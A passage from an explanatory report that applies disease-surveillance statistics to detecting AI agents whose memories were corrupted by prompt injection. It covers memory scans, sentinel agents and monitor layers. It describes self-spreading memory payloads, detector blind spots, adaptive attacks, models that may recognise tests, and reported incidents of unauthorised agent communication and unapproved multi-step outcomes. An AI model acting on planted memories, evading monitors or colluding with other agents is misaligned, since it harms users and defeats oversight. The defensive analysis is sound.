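which is about 0.12 percentage points here, more than the prevalence itself. The reason is that the number of false alarms typically varies by about ten from one scan to the next, and there are only ten carriers in the sample. An approximate 95% range for the fleet would run from no carriers to about 3,300.

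The estimate can also fall below zero. This happens whenever the scan flags fewer than 100 stores, which would occur in about one scan in five. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two main problems. A lab that scanned weekly and recorded negative estimates as zero would report about 450 carriers on average in a fleet that had none, because chance could then only push the estimate up. Keeping the negative values in the records avoids this.

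Their other objection is that the method treats the test's accuracy as known, when it is only an estimate. In this example, errors in the specificity matter most. If the true specificity were 99.1% instead of 99%, the lab's estimate would fall slightly below zero on average. If it were 98.9%, the estimate would average 0.21%, twice the true prevalence. Scanning all one million agents would not remove this error.

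Rogan and Gladen gave a second formula for the standard error, which accounts for uncertainty in the test's accuracy. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to HIV tests in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women and girls who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

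By the same formula, labs estimating a low prevalence mostly need clean memories to test their detectors on, though they usually test them on attacks. If the lab in the fleet example had measured its scan's specificity on 1,000 stores that it knew to be clean, the standard error would be 0.37 percentage points instead of 0.12. With 10,000 clean stores, it would be 0.16. By contrast, measuring the sensitivity on just 100 known carriers would add almost nothing to the error.

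Those memories also have to resemble the fleet's. Edwards and colleagues stress that accuracy figures must apply to the population under study. A lab could guarantee clean memories by creating test agents that never read outside material, but those memories would lack the odd preferences and half-finished instructions that real users leave behind, so the scan would probably raise fewer false alarms on them than on the fleet's.

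The test's accuracy must also stay constant. *From case counts to probability sampling* applies the correction to a simulated year of weekly disease surveys and notes that it is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics do not change. If an update made agents write preferences as commands, the number of flagged stores could double overnight without any new carriers.

The standard error is only a rough guide when the scan finds few carriers. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Bayesian methods can rule out impossible prevalences from the start, but at low prevalence the result may depend heavily on the lab's prior assumptions.

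### Adding a second test

The share of flagged stores that really belong to carriers is the scan's positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as

PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)]

For the memory scan it is about 8%. Testing the flagged stores a second time improves this a lot for little extra work. Suppose the second test has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

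| | Scan alone | Scan and second test |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Clean stores flagged | 100 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 90% |
| Standard error of the prevalence | 0.12 points | 0.036 points |

With only 109 extra tests, the lab cuts the standard error by more than two thirds. Even a perfect scan of 10,000 stores would have a standard error of 0.032 points, so almost all the remaining standard error comes from the sample size. The second test can't find carriers that the first one missed.

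The same second test would reduce the conversation monitor's false alarms from 100 a day to one. About one alarm in five would then be real, but a real alarm would still come only once every three or four days.

Most of the benefit depends on the two tests making independent errors. If a legitimate but strange rule from the user triggers a false alarm in the first test, it may do the same in a similar second test. If the second test repeated 20% of the first one's false alarms, 20 clean stores would remain flagged and only 30% of the final positives would be carriers. Running the same classifier twice would help very little. Tracing each flagged entry to the conversation or document it came from is a better second test because it uses different evidence.

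### When a sample finds nothing

If a lab scans 10,000 stores and finds no carriers, the prevalence could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit. If the prevalence is p, the chance that n randomly chosen stores are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the prevalence is below 3/n. For 10,000 stores the limit is 0.03%, or 300 agents in a fleet of one million.

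That figure is correct only if the test detects every compromise. With a sensitivity of 90%, the limit is 3/(0.9 × 10,000), or about 333 agents per million. The rule also applies only when no alarms remain unexplained, so a lab can use it only after a second test has cleared the flagged stores.

A clean sample of conversations is much weaker evidence than a clean sample of stores. If the lab reads 100,000 conversations with 90% sensitivity and finds no activations, fewer than about 3.3 in every 100,000 conversations contain one. Since a carrier activates in only one conversation in 300, up to 1% of agents, or 10,000, could still be carriers. This upper limit is 30 times as high as the one from stores, although the lab reads ten times as many conversations. It also depends on the one-in-300 figure and doesn't count carriers that never activate.

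An upper limit on the number of carriers soon goes out of date if the compromise is spreading. At 10% growth a day, 333 carriers would become 1,000 in less than 12 days.

### Carriers in the same organisation

These formulas assume that the lab picks agents independently. Corruption that spreads through shared files tends to affect whole organisations, so agents from the same organisation provide less information than an equal number of unrelated ones.

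Suppose the fleet belongs to 10,000 organisations with 100 agents each, and the 1,000 carriers are all the agents in ten of them. A lab that scans one agent from each organisation will include exactly ten carriers among its 10,000 stores. A lab that scans every agent in 100 organisations also examines 10,000 stores, but has about a 90% chance of missing all ten affected organisations. If it does scan an affected organisation, it will usually find 100 carriers and conclude that the prevalence is 1%.

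Clustering is usually less extreme than this. Statisticians measure it with the intracluster correlation ρ, which is zero if agents in an organisation are no more alike than agents in general, and one if they are all the same. With m agents from each organisation, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.05 and the lab scans 100 agents from each organisation, the design effect is 5.95. The 10,000 stores then provide about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. If none of them is corrupt, the upper limit is about 0.18% instead of 0.03%, or 1,800 agents instead of 300. Nobody has published a value of ρ for corrupted memories. In the small simulated workflows of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the share of assistants corrupted ranged from none to all on two of the models, so ρ may well be high.

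False alarms can cluster too. If an organisation gives all its agents the same standing rule and the scan wrongly flags it as injected, the lab gets 100 false alarms at once. The standard error calculated earlier would then be too small, even if no carriers were clustered.

### Testing memories in groups

When most people are healthy, laboratories can save work by mixing several blood samples and testing the mixture. If the test is negative, everyone in the group is clear, and if it is positive, the laboratory tests each person separately. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed this in 1943 to screen American army recruits for syphilis.

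With groups of g samples and a perfect test, the average number of tests per person is

1/g + 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the best group size is about 32, and the laboratory needs only about 630 tests for 10,000 people. At 10%, the best size is four, and the laboratory needs about 5,900 tests. Above roughly 30%, the method saves no tests.

Pooling is less useful for memories. The cost of having a language model read text depends mainly on its length, so reading 32 stores together costs about as much as reading them separately. False alarms also limit the savings. If 1% of clean stores contain a rule that the scan mistakes for an attack, more than a quarter of groups of 32 will contain at least one such store. The best group size would then be about ten, and the lab would need about a fifth as many tests as without pooling, rather than a sixteenth.

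Pooling saves more work when each test takes a lot of work regardless of how many agents it covers, as when a person has to set up an isolated copy of an agent and watch what it does. The lab could load several agents' memories into one copy. But the copy would then be less likely to retrieve the corrupted entry from among many more harmless ones, just as mixing blood samples dilutes a virus. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a history of 48 harmless conversations stopped the attack completely in one memory system. A negative result for a group would therefore be less reassuring than one for a single agent.

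A simpler way to save work is to review identical entries only once. If a company's link has planted the same sentence in 400 memories, one reading settles all 400 cases, although the lab still has to count each agent.

### How accurate are the detectors?

The best published detection results come from small numbers of cases, and some concern incoming documents rather than stored memories. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models as they read clean and poisoned documents. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best probe on each model scored between 0.93 and 0.99, and as few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

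Probes did not transfer well between models. When the researchers compared models using only their main directions of variation, a probe trained on one model scored 0.48–0.54 on another, about the same as guessing. Rotating one model's internal space to match the other's raised this to 0.74–0.85 for nearly all pairs. Probes trained on the target model itself scored 0.77–0.88 in the same comparison, so the change of model explained little of the remaining gap to a perfect score. A lab that replaces the model behind its fleet should still expect to retrain its probes.

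AUROC overstates how well a detector finds rare cases, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. The table gives the sensitivity at high specificity, assuming that the scores for both kinds of document follow bell curves with the same spread.

| AUROC | Where it comes from | Sensitivity at 99% specificity | Sensitivity at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
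| 0.99 | Probe on the best model | 83% | 58% |
| 0.93 | Probe on the worst model | 41% | 16% |
| 0.85 | Best transfer after rotation | 19% | 5% |
| 0.74 | Worst transfer after rotation | 8% | 1.5% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and the far ends, which matter most here, are the least certain. But even a probe with an AUROC as high as 0.93 might miss five in six poisoned documents at the specificity assumed for the conversation monitor.

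*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested whether an off-the-shelf classifier could detect signs of prompt injection in stored memories, given one agent's list of memories at a time. The classifier flagged all 104 corrupted lists and none of the 104 clean ones, and the scores of the two groups were far apart.

By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 104 lists means only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 2.9%. At 2.9%, a scan of the whole fleet would flag about 29,000 clean agents along with the 1,000 carriers. A scan could therefore score perfectly on a test of this size and still be nearly useless for estimating a prevalence of 0.1%.

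The clean lists also contained only facts and preferences. When the researchers added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering, the classifier flagged all 24 lists. They then asked it instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. With this question, it wrongly flagged four of the 24 and still caught every corrupted list from the main test. The four false alarms came from routine rules about handling data, such as archiving chat logs every week.

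The classifier wrongly flagged four of the 24 clean lists that contained instructions, or 17%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 37%. If 30% of the fleet's stores had such entries, and all false alarms came from them, about 5% of all clean stores would be flagged. A scan of 10,000 stores would then produce about 500 false alarms, compared with nine carriers. Before using the classifier to estimate prevalence, a lab would need to find out how often its own users leave instructions in memory.

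The researchers also found errors in the labels used to evaluate the classifier. The classifier flagged 14 of the 54 memories that the study's own judge had labelled clean, and all 14 contained the complete malicious instruction. The judge had been labelling whether the agent wrote the text during the current interaction, so it passed text that was already there. Those labels would have put the classifier's specificity at 74%, although it raised no false alarms on the 40 memories that were actually clean. A Rogan–Gladen correction would carry labelling errors like these into the estimated number of carriers.

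### Payloads the detector has never seen

All 104 corrupted lists in the main test came from one attack template, filled in with different goals. The classifier also caught five lists from a variant held back from the main test. The researchers call this weak evidence that it generalises, because the variant had the same structure. The classifier caught 11 of 12 versions written in different styles, but it missed four out of five when the memory held only a false belief, without any instruction to the agent. In that study, such a belief can't make the agent spread the corruption, but it can change what the agent does, so the agent is a carrier.

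Detectors tend to do worse on unknown payloads partly because the known ones are those that someone noticed, so a collection of past cases contains too many that are easy to notice. Attackers can also change their methods in response to a defence. In one test by Pulipaka and colleagues, strengthened instructions to Kimi-K2.6 cut the share of false memories it stored to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised the share to 64.6%. Those instructions were meant to prevent false memories, not detect them, but a detector tuned to one attack could lose accuracy in the same way.

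Suppose that half of the fleet's 1,000 carriers have familiar payloads, which the scan catches 95% of the time, and half have unfamiliar ones, which it catches 20% of the time. The scan's true sensitivity is then 57.5%. A lab that had tested only familiar payloads would use 95% in the correction and estimate about 605 carriers, even if a second test removed every false alarm. Scanning more agents would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the underestimate.

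A lab can get a more realistic figure by sorting known attacks into families, developing the detector on all but one family, and testing it on the one left out. If the lab repeats this for each family, the worst result is probably a better guide than the average to how well the detector will work on a new attack. Even the worst result is likely to be optimistic, since an entirely new attack may resemble none of the families.

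The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced a similar problem when it used a monitor to count AI models' attempts to cheat in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand, and described the counts as lower bounds. This is reasonable if few false alarms remain. But for a condition as rare as a latent compromise, even a few false alarms could outnumber the real cases, and the count would then be neither a lower nor an upper bound.

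### Testing agents with likely triggers

A lab can raise the relevant subject itself instead of waiting for a user to do it. In a challenge test, the lab copies an agent and its memory into an isolated environment, replaces its real tools with harmless imitations, and gives it tasks that might activate a corrupted memory. For example, the lab would give the invoice agent an invoice to send. Using a copy also keeps the test from adding entries to the original agent's memory.

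In the fleet example, a carrier has a one in 300 chance of activating in an ordinary conversation and a 60% chance when a task raises the right subject. One well-chosen task therefore produces, on average, about as many activations as 180 ordinary conversations.

The measurements by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest a similar range. Multiplying their rates of retrieval and use for each model gives a success rate of 56–85% for related tasks involving actions and 39–81% for related requests for advice. For unrelated tasks involving actions, the rate is about 1–2%. The success of a challenge test therefore depends on how well the lab guesses the subjects of the false memories. If the lab tries one task on each of 20 common subjects, and these cover half of the false memories in the fleet, it will find about 30% of carriers.

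Repeating each task three times would raise this to 47% if every attempt had an independent 60% chance. It would help much less if, as discussed earlier, some carriers always act on the memory and others never do. No number of ordinary tasks will reveal a memory that takes effect only on a certain date, after a rare phrase or once the agent has a permission it does not have yet.

When an agent acts on a false memory, the lab learns that the corruption can cause harm, which a scan of the text can't show. But an unusual action doesn't prove corruption, because the user may want copies of invoices sent to an outside bookkeeper. The lab still has to trace the entry to its source.

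Challenge tests are less reliable if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Privacy

Most of the people whose data a lab examines will have clean agents. In the conversation sample, a reviewer would open about 3,000 harmless conversations a month to find nine activations. In the memory scan, about 100 of the 109 flagged stores belong to users with clean agents, and a store may hold years of personal detail. An automated second test reduces the error and also limits the intrusion on users' privacy, because a reviewer then has to open only about ten stores.

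Another option is to let analysts see only summaries. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones, and gives analysts descriptions of the groups without identifying details. To protect individuals, it leaves out groups that are too small. This works well for finding common uses of an assistant, but it removes rare events such as an early compromise. If a group needed 100 conversations to appear, and the lab fed a 1% sample of the fleet's conversations into the system, 1,000 carriers would take about 300 days to produce enough activations in the sample, even if all the activations looked alike.

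Summaries may work better on memories than on conversations when one false entry has spread widely. If thousands of memory stores contained the same recommendation for the same company, a group that large would still appear in the summary, and an analyst might notice it without reading any user's memory. The summary would also have to keep a record of where the recommendation came from, because thousands of customers might genuinely like the company.

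A lab can also run its detector automatically and release only the total number of flagged stores. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only that count from the sample, but it also requires the detector's specificity. Measuring specificity on real memories means someone must check whether flagged entries are harmless. Volunteers could provide those memories, although they may keep tidier notes than other people.

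Randomly reversing some results protects users further but makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the scan were perfect, but each agent reported the opposite of its true result 10% of the time, so that nobody could prove anything about a user from a single report. The correction would still work, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. With 10,000 agents, however, the standard error would be 0.38 percentage points, almost four times the prevalence. The lab would need reports from the whole fleet to reduce it to 0.04 percentage points.

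The lab can't search the past conversations or stored memories of some agents. Certain business customers have agreements that stop the lab from keeping their data, and coding agents often store their memory files on the user's own computer. The lab may be able to check such conversations as they happen, but it can't go back to them when a new kind of attack is discovered. Customers could run a scanner themselves and send back only the counts, if they were willing.

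Suppose 30% of the fleet's agents belong to such customers and the lab finds a prevalence of 0.1% among the rest. If the excluded agents had half that prevalence, the figure for the whole fleet would be 0.085%, and if they had five times that prevalence, it would be 0.22%. Businesses that insist on these terms may be more careful than average, but their agents may also have more tools and share more files. The lab can't tell from the sample which effect is larger, so it should report its estimate as covering 70% of the fleet.

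## How should a lab design its surveillance?

Before a lab knows of any compromise, it can work out how many carriers the fleet is likely to have when the lab finds the first one. Plant-health inspectors have a simple formula for the same question, which they face when checking nurseries and orchards for a new disease.

### How large a compromise will be when first noticed

Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, studied programmes that take N samples every Δ days while a disease grows at rate r. The expected prevalence at first detection is the rate of growth divided by the rate of sampling:

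r × Δ / N

Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, give a version for imperfect tests. If a test has sensitivity Se and can't detect an infection during its first d days, the expected prevalence becomes

(r × Δ) / (Se × N) × e^(rd)

The last factor is how much the disease grows during those d days.

Suppose a lab scans 1,000 random memory stores a day with 90% sensitivity, and corruption is detectable as soon as the agent stores it. With r = 0.1 per day, the expected prevalence at first detection is 0.1/(0.9 × 1,000), or about 0.011%. In the fleet of one million agents, that is 111 carriers.

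The average number of new carriers that appear before the scan finds a carrier doesn't depend on when the compromise began. When the fleet has ten carriers, the scan has a 0.9% chance of finding one that day, and one new carrier appears. With 100 carriers, the chance is about 9%, and ten new ones appear. In both cases, the chance of detection is about 0.9% for each new carrier, so the average is 111.

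Suppose the lab instead reads 100,000 random conversations a day, also with 90% sensitivity. Only one in 300 of a carrier's conversations contains an activation, so the chance of detecting a carrier from one of its conversations is 0.9/300, or 0.3%. The formula gives 0.1/(0.003 × 100,000), which corresponds to 333 carriers.

| Design | Carriers at first detection, on average | Upper limit in 95% of outbreaks |
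|---|---|---|
| Read 100,000 conversations a day for activations | 333 | 1,000 |
| Scan 1,000 random stores a day | 111 | 333 |
| Do both | 83 | 250 |

The upper limits are three times the averages because the number of carriers at first detection follows an exponential distribution. At 10% growth a day, detecting a compromise at 111 carriers instead of 333 gives 11 more days of warning.

A lab couldn't learn which design is better from a single outbreak. If it ran both, the conversation monitor would still find the compromise first in one in four outbreaks. Mastin and colleagues found even greater variation when they simulated two ways of detecting a plant disease. The disease was typically 1.9 times as prevalent when one method found it as when the other did, but the ratio ranged from about 1/21 to 73 across individual pairs of simulated outbreaks.

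### False alarms and follow-up

The formula assumes that the lab investigates every alarm and recognises the real one. With the error rates used earlier, the conversation monitor raises about 100 false alarms a day and the memory scan about ten. A compromise that starts with one carrier takes about 58 days to reach 333 carriers and 47 days to reach 111. The lab would therefore investigate about 5,800 false alarms before its first real case with the conversation monitor, and about 470 with the memory scan.

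Staff who have seen thousands of false alarms may start to skip some. If they investigated only a random tenth of alarms, the expected number of carriers at first detection would rise tenfold, to 3,330 for conversations and 1,110 for stores. The automated second test described earlier is a much better way to reduce the work. It would cut false alarms by 99%, and because it misses only 5% of real cases, the expected numbers would rise only to 351 and 117.

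### When reading conversations works better

The memory scan detects the compromise earlier in this comparison because corrupted memories seldom activate. If they activated in more than one conversation in 100, the conversation monitor would detect it first.

The scan also does worse on unfamiliar payloads. With the 20% sensitivity assumed earlier for these, it would find its first case at about 500 carriers, compared with 333 for a monitor that still recognised 90% of the resulting misbehaviour. The two would find their first case at the same number of carriers if the scan's sensitivity were 30%. A lab has good reason to run both, since an instruction that looks harmless in storage may cause an obviously wrong payment.

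A conversation monitor works much better if it can see which memories the system retrieved. In the earlier example, the system retrieved the corrupted entry in about 5.4% of carriers' conversations. A monitor that recognised 90% of those retrievals would find the first case at about 21 carriers. But a corrupted entry is probably about as hard to recognise in a retrieval log as in the store, so this monitor would have the same trouble with unfamiliar payloads.

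Cost can also change the ranking. Under these assumptions, scanning one store is as useful as reading 300 conversations, so scanning stores is cheaper unless checking one store costs more than 300 times as much as checking one conversation. That might happen if a user's agreement required a person to read the store.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes continuous sampling, but it stays roughly accurate when the gaps between scans are short. Scanning 7,000 stores once a week instead of 1,000 a day raises the average number of carriers only from 111 to about 116. Scanning 30,000 stores once a month doubles it to about 224, because the compromise can grow 20-fold between scans.

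Delays are harmful for the same reason. If the scan reads backups that are seven days old, the expected number of carriers doubles. Delay can affect the conversation monitor even more, because the figure of 333 assumes that a carrier can activate from the first day. If no corrupted memory could activate for its first 30 days, and each then activated at the usual rate, the average would be about 6,700.

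The rule also assumes exponential growth from a small start. Parnell and colleagues found that it held up in simulations of diseases spreading across a landscape and in data from real epidemics. But if a popular skill corrupts 100 agents a day and they don't corrupt one another, the scan would find its first case at about 420 carriers on average and the conversation monitor at about 720. Since growth may be local or have a common source, a lab should use 111 and 333 to compare designs rather than to forecast the number of carriers at first detection.

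### Paying for an earlier test

A test that detects infections earlier isn't always worth its price. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of finding *Phytophthora ramorum*, a fungus-like organism that attacks rhododendrons and larches in Britain.

| | Rapid test kit | Visual inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per plant, including the visit | £16 | £10 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 65% |
| Days before it can detect an infection | 3 | 14 |

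Detecting the disease at a given prevalence cost 1.9 times as much with the kit. The disease grows by only about 0.3% a day, so finding an infection 11 days sooner hardly reduces the number of plants that an inspector has to check. The general formula for the ratio of costs is

[(c₁/Se₁) / (c₂/Se₂)] × e^(−r(d₂ − d₁))

where c is the cost of one test, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the kit and the inspection. The kit becomes the cheaper choice once growth exceeds about 6% a day. At the fleet's 10%, it would cost about 35% less than inspection. A lab could make the same calculation when choosing between a slow, cheap memory scan and one that checks each entry as the agent writes it.

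### A random panel

To estimate prevalence, a lab could choose a panel of agents at random and scan the same agents repeatedly. This also measures incidence, because each scan shows which agents have become carriers since the last one. False alarms become easier to handle too, since a reviewer who has cleared a user's strange but legitimate rule doesn't have to read it again at the next scan.

Scanning the same agents too often wastes effort. A lab that scanned the memory stores of the same 1,000 agents every day would find nothing until one of those agents became a carrier, at roughly 1,000 carriers overall rather than 111. If the lab scanned each member of a 30,000-agent panel once a month, it would still scan 1,000 stores a day but would find its first case at about 117 carriers. The larger panel can therefore be used both to detect compromises early and to estimate prevalence.

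Over time, the panel becomes less corrupted than the fleet, because the lab can't responsibly leave a carrier corrupted after finding it. In the steady fleet from earlier, with a prevalence of 0.6% and a mean time to removal of 60 days, suppose the lab scans the panel monthly and cleans every carrier it finds. The first scan shows 0.6%, but later ones show only about 0.24%. The lab should therefore estimate new corruption from the later scans and prevalence from members' first scans. To keep getting first scans, it has to replace part of the panel regularly, and the replacements should include agents created since the panel began.

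A panel is poor at finding compromises confined to a few agents. If 20 agents in one company are carriers, a panel of 30,000 will miss all of them more than half the time.

### Screening the files that many agents read

In the file-sharing simulations, the assistants that spread compromises most were those whose files many others read. A lab could therefore scan shared files whenever they change, starting with the most widely read. Catching a corrupted template before 500 agents open it prevents far more harm than finding one of those agents afterwards.

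In the same simulations, highly connected agents were no more likely than others to end up corrupted, so scanning them might not find more carriers per scan. However, finding a carrier among them could prevent more transmissions than finding one elsewhere. A lab that wants to reduce R would therefore scan them often, but a lab that only wants to count carriers has little reason to prefer them.

*A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* covers a similar choice for insect-borne plant diseases, where inspectors can sample the plants or the insects. Shared files resemble the insects because they carry corruption between agents whose memories are otherwise separate. Early in an outbreak, each extra sample helps most in the group with the highest prevalence × sensitivity ÷ cost. That group might be the files in an office where people share the same few templates, but the agents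 in an office where each person works alone.

A lab that screens incoming files still needs to check what its agents have stored. Screening files is like inspecting plants at a border, and *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens* notes that plant quarantine and border inspections often fail. A corrupted memory can also bypass file scanners entirely, for example by arriving through a link that the user clicks.

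A lab could also monitor outgoing connections. In the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, carriers had to contact an outside service each time they passed the corruption on. If the agents of several unrelated users suddenly began sending files to the same unfamiliar service, connection logs could reveal this without anyone's memory being read. According to the study, however, such a connection may look routine. The version of the attack that needed no outside service would leave no such sign.

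### Why targeted samples need weights

Suppose the fleet has 10,000 highly connected agents, including 100 carriers, and 990,000 other agents, including 900 carriers. The true prevalence is 0.1%. A lab that scans 1,000 agents from each group with a perfect test will find about 11 carriers among the 2,000 and might report a prevalence of 0.55%, more than five times the true figure.

The lab can correct this with weights, as in the earlier example of risky conversations. Each connected agent in the sample counts as ten agents, and each of the others counts as 990.

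But the scan of the second group has a 40% chance of finding no carriers, in which case the lab would estimate only about 100 in the whole fleet. It would estimate about 1,090 if the scan found one carrier and about 2,080 if it found two. A panel of random agents gives a steadier estimate for the same number of scans.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a targeted sample at OpenAI. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and these were about twice as likely to violate the company's rules for model behaviour. An unweighted estimate from such a sample would be about double the true violation rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, a formal version of weighting, to estimate how often a model produces harmful output that random sampling would rarely find.

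To weight its sample, a lab must know each agent's chance of selection. It knows this when it draws agents from a list, but not when it finds them through user complaints or by tracing a compromise from one carrier to another. The lab should keep cases found in those ways in its case records and leave them out of the prevalence estimate.

### Sentinel agents

Public health departments in some places keep chickens outdoors and test their blood for West Nile virus. An infection in a bird that tested negative last month shows that the virus is in the area. A lab could similarly run sentinel agents whose starting memories it knows in full. It could give them ordinary work and access to the same shared files and websites as users' agents, then check their memories for entries it can't explain.

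Sentinels produce few false alarms because no user has given them strange rules. They also show almost exactly when corruption happened and what the sentinel had just read. Staff can inspect their memories freely because they contain nobody's private details. The lab has to keep sentinels from sending anything to real agents, because a corrupted sentinel could spread the compromise.

Sentinel agents are slow to give warning unless they encounter more contaminated material than ordinary agents do. With 1,000 sentinels that were as exposed as other agents, the first sentinel would become a carrier when the fleet had about 1,000 carriers. If each sentinel read 20 times as much shared material as an ordinary agent, the first would become a carrier when the fleet had about 50, but the sentinels' rate of corruption would no longer represent the fleet's.

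A month with no new carriers among the sentinels is only weak reassurance. For 1,000 ordinary sentinels observed for 30 days, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one corruption per 10,000 agents a day, which still allows 100 new carriers a day in the fleet of one million.

Sentinels would miss an attack that enters through a company's private files, because they can't read those. They would also miss one that depends on habits they lack, such as clicking shopping-site links that prompt an assistant to remember a brand.

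### Saved copies of memory

A lab that keeps old copies of memory stores can search them whenever it discovers a new payload. Hospitals and researchers can likewise test stored blood for a virus that nobody knew about when they collected the samples.

Suppose a lab finds a new payload when 333 agents are carriers. It searches the weekly copies from the past month and finds 165 carriers a week ago, 82 the week before, then 41 and 20. The lab can now see that the number has doubled about every seven days, without waiting to watch it grow. The copies also narrow down when each agent became a carrier, which the lab needs to know to estimate the silent period.

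Storage would cost little. If each memory takes up 100 kilobytes, 30 daily copies for a million agents would total three terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Searching them for the exact wording takes little compute. Finding rewritten versions requires a language model and more compute, so the lab might search every copy for the wording but only a random sample for the meaning.

A search for a newly discovered payload gives no information about other payloads. It also misses entries that an agent stored and lost between two copies of its memory, and entries that users have since asked the lab to delete. If old copies disappear more often than recent ones, the compromise will seem to have grown faster than it did.

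OpenAI did something similar with transcripts when it investigated the July 2026 incident. It ran its latest monitors over records of earlier training and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Using the same monitors for the whole period avoids the false rise that upgrading them partway through can cause.

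### Tracing where an entry came from

A provenance record links each memory entry to the document, message or conversation it came from, and each file to the agents that wrote and read it. When a lab finds a carrier, it can follow the links forward to the agents that the carrier may have corrupted, or back to whatever corrupted it.

When spread is uneven, it pays to trace backwards first. A carrier that corrupts many agents is more likely to be the source of any given case than one that corrupts few. If carriers corrupt R others on average, with dispersion k, the source of a randomly chosen carrier has corrupted an average of

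1 + R + R/k

With the early values from the file-sharing simulations, R = 1.66 and k = 0.79, the source would have passed the compromise to about 4.8 agents on average, including the original carrier. Tracing back to the source and then forward would thus find about 3.8 other carriers, compared with 1.7 from tracing forward from the original carrier. Those simulations used attacks tuned to spread, so the numbers would differ in a real fleet, but tracing back first should still find more carriers wherever a few files have most of the readers.

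Tracing is the most direct way to measure R and the generation interval, since it shows which agent corrupted which, and when. Recent carriers will seem to have spread little because they haven't had time to, so the lab should leave them out of the average or correct for this.

Provenance records can't link text to its source after a person copies it by hand from one document to another, or after a memory system merges several entries into a summary without keeping their sources. Like the case records, provenance records should be stored where the agents can't edit them.

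### What labs run now

OpenAI has described its monitoring in some detail since July 2026. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company monitored models' written reasoning in many large training runs and in a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra models, the rule covers every use of tools.

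OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring: probes on the model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Layers save money if the cheap ones run on everything and the expensive ones only on what looks suspicious. But each layer can also miss real cases. If a real case had to pass through four layers, and each flagged 90% of the real cases it received, only 66% would reach a person.

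OpenAI tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. An audit can show what the monitors miss only if it includes traffic they did not flag, preferably chosen at random.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company began to monitor whole trajectories instead of single actions. A model built to work alone for long periods had taken a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it and alert the user.

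OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the replay tested the monitor on familiar failures, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way again. OpenAI has since tuned the system to interrupt people less often. A lab that does this should measure how much sensitivity it loses. If tuning cut the memory scan's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, the fleet would have 167 carriers at first detection instead of 111.

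For agents with memory, monitoring even a whole session may not be enough. If the invoice agent stores the false preference in one session and acts on it in another 30 days later, a monitor that keeps nothing from earlier sessions will see only an agent that appears to follow its user's wishes. The monitor would need to see where the preference came from.

A lab can only sample agents it knows about. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every workload in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI built the system to stop models quickly, and it halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI could also draw a random sample from the system's list of workloads, but it would need a separate list for customers' agents.

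The decision itself can take much longer. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That limit is more than fast enough for slow spread, since a compromise growing by 10% a day grows by only 0.2% in half an hour. But on the first evening of the July board, the number of agents posting doubled about every half hour.

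OpenAI also studies conversations with the public. The LASER method, described earlier, picks out conversations worth checking, and the judges Sheahan describes read only conversations whose users' settings allow it. Users' reactions can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a weak way to find a corrupted memory, because a user whose assistant recommends a brand planted in its memory may be happy with the answer.

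OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, make the problem more pressing. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. A separate check runs before they act. This check can block an action triggered by corrupted memory but leave the memory in place, so a lab could treat each blocked action as a reason to inspect the agent's memory.

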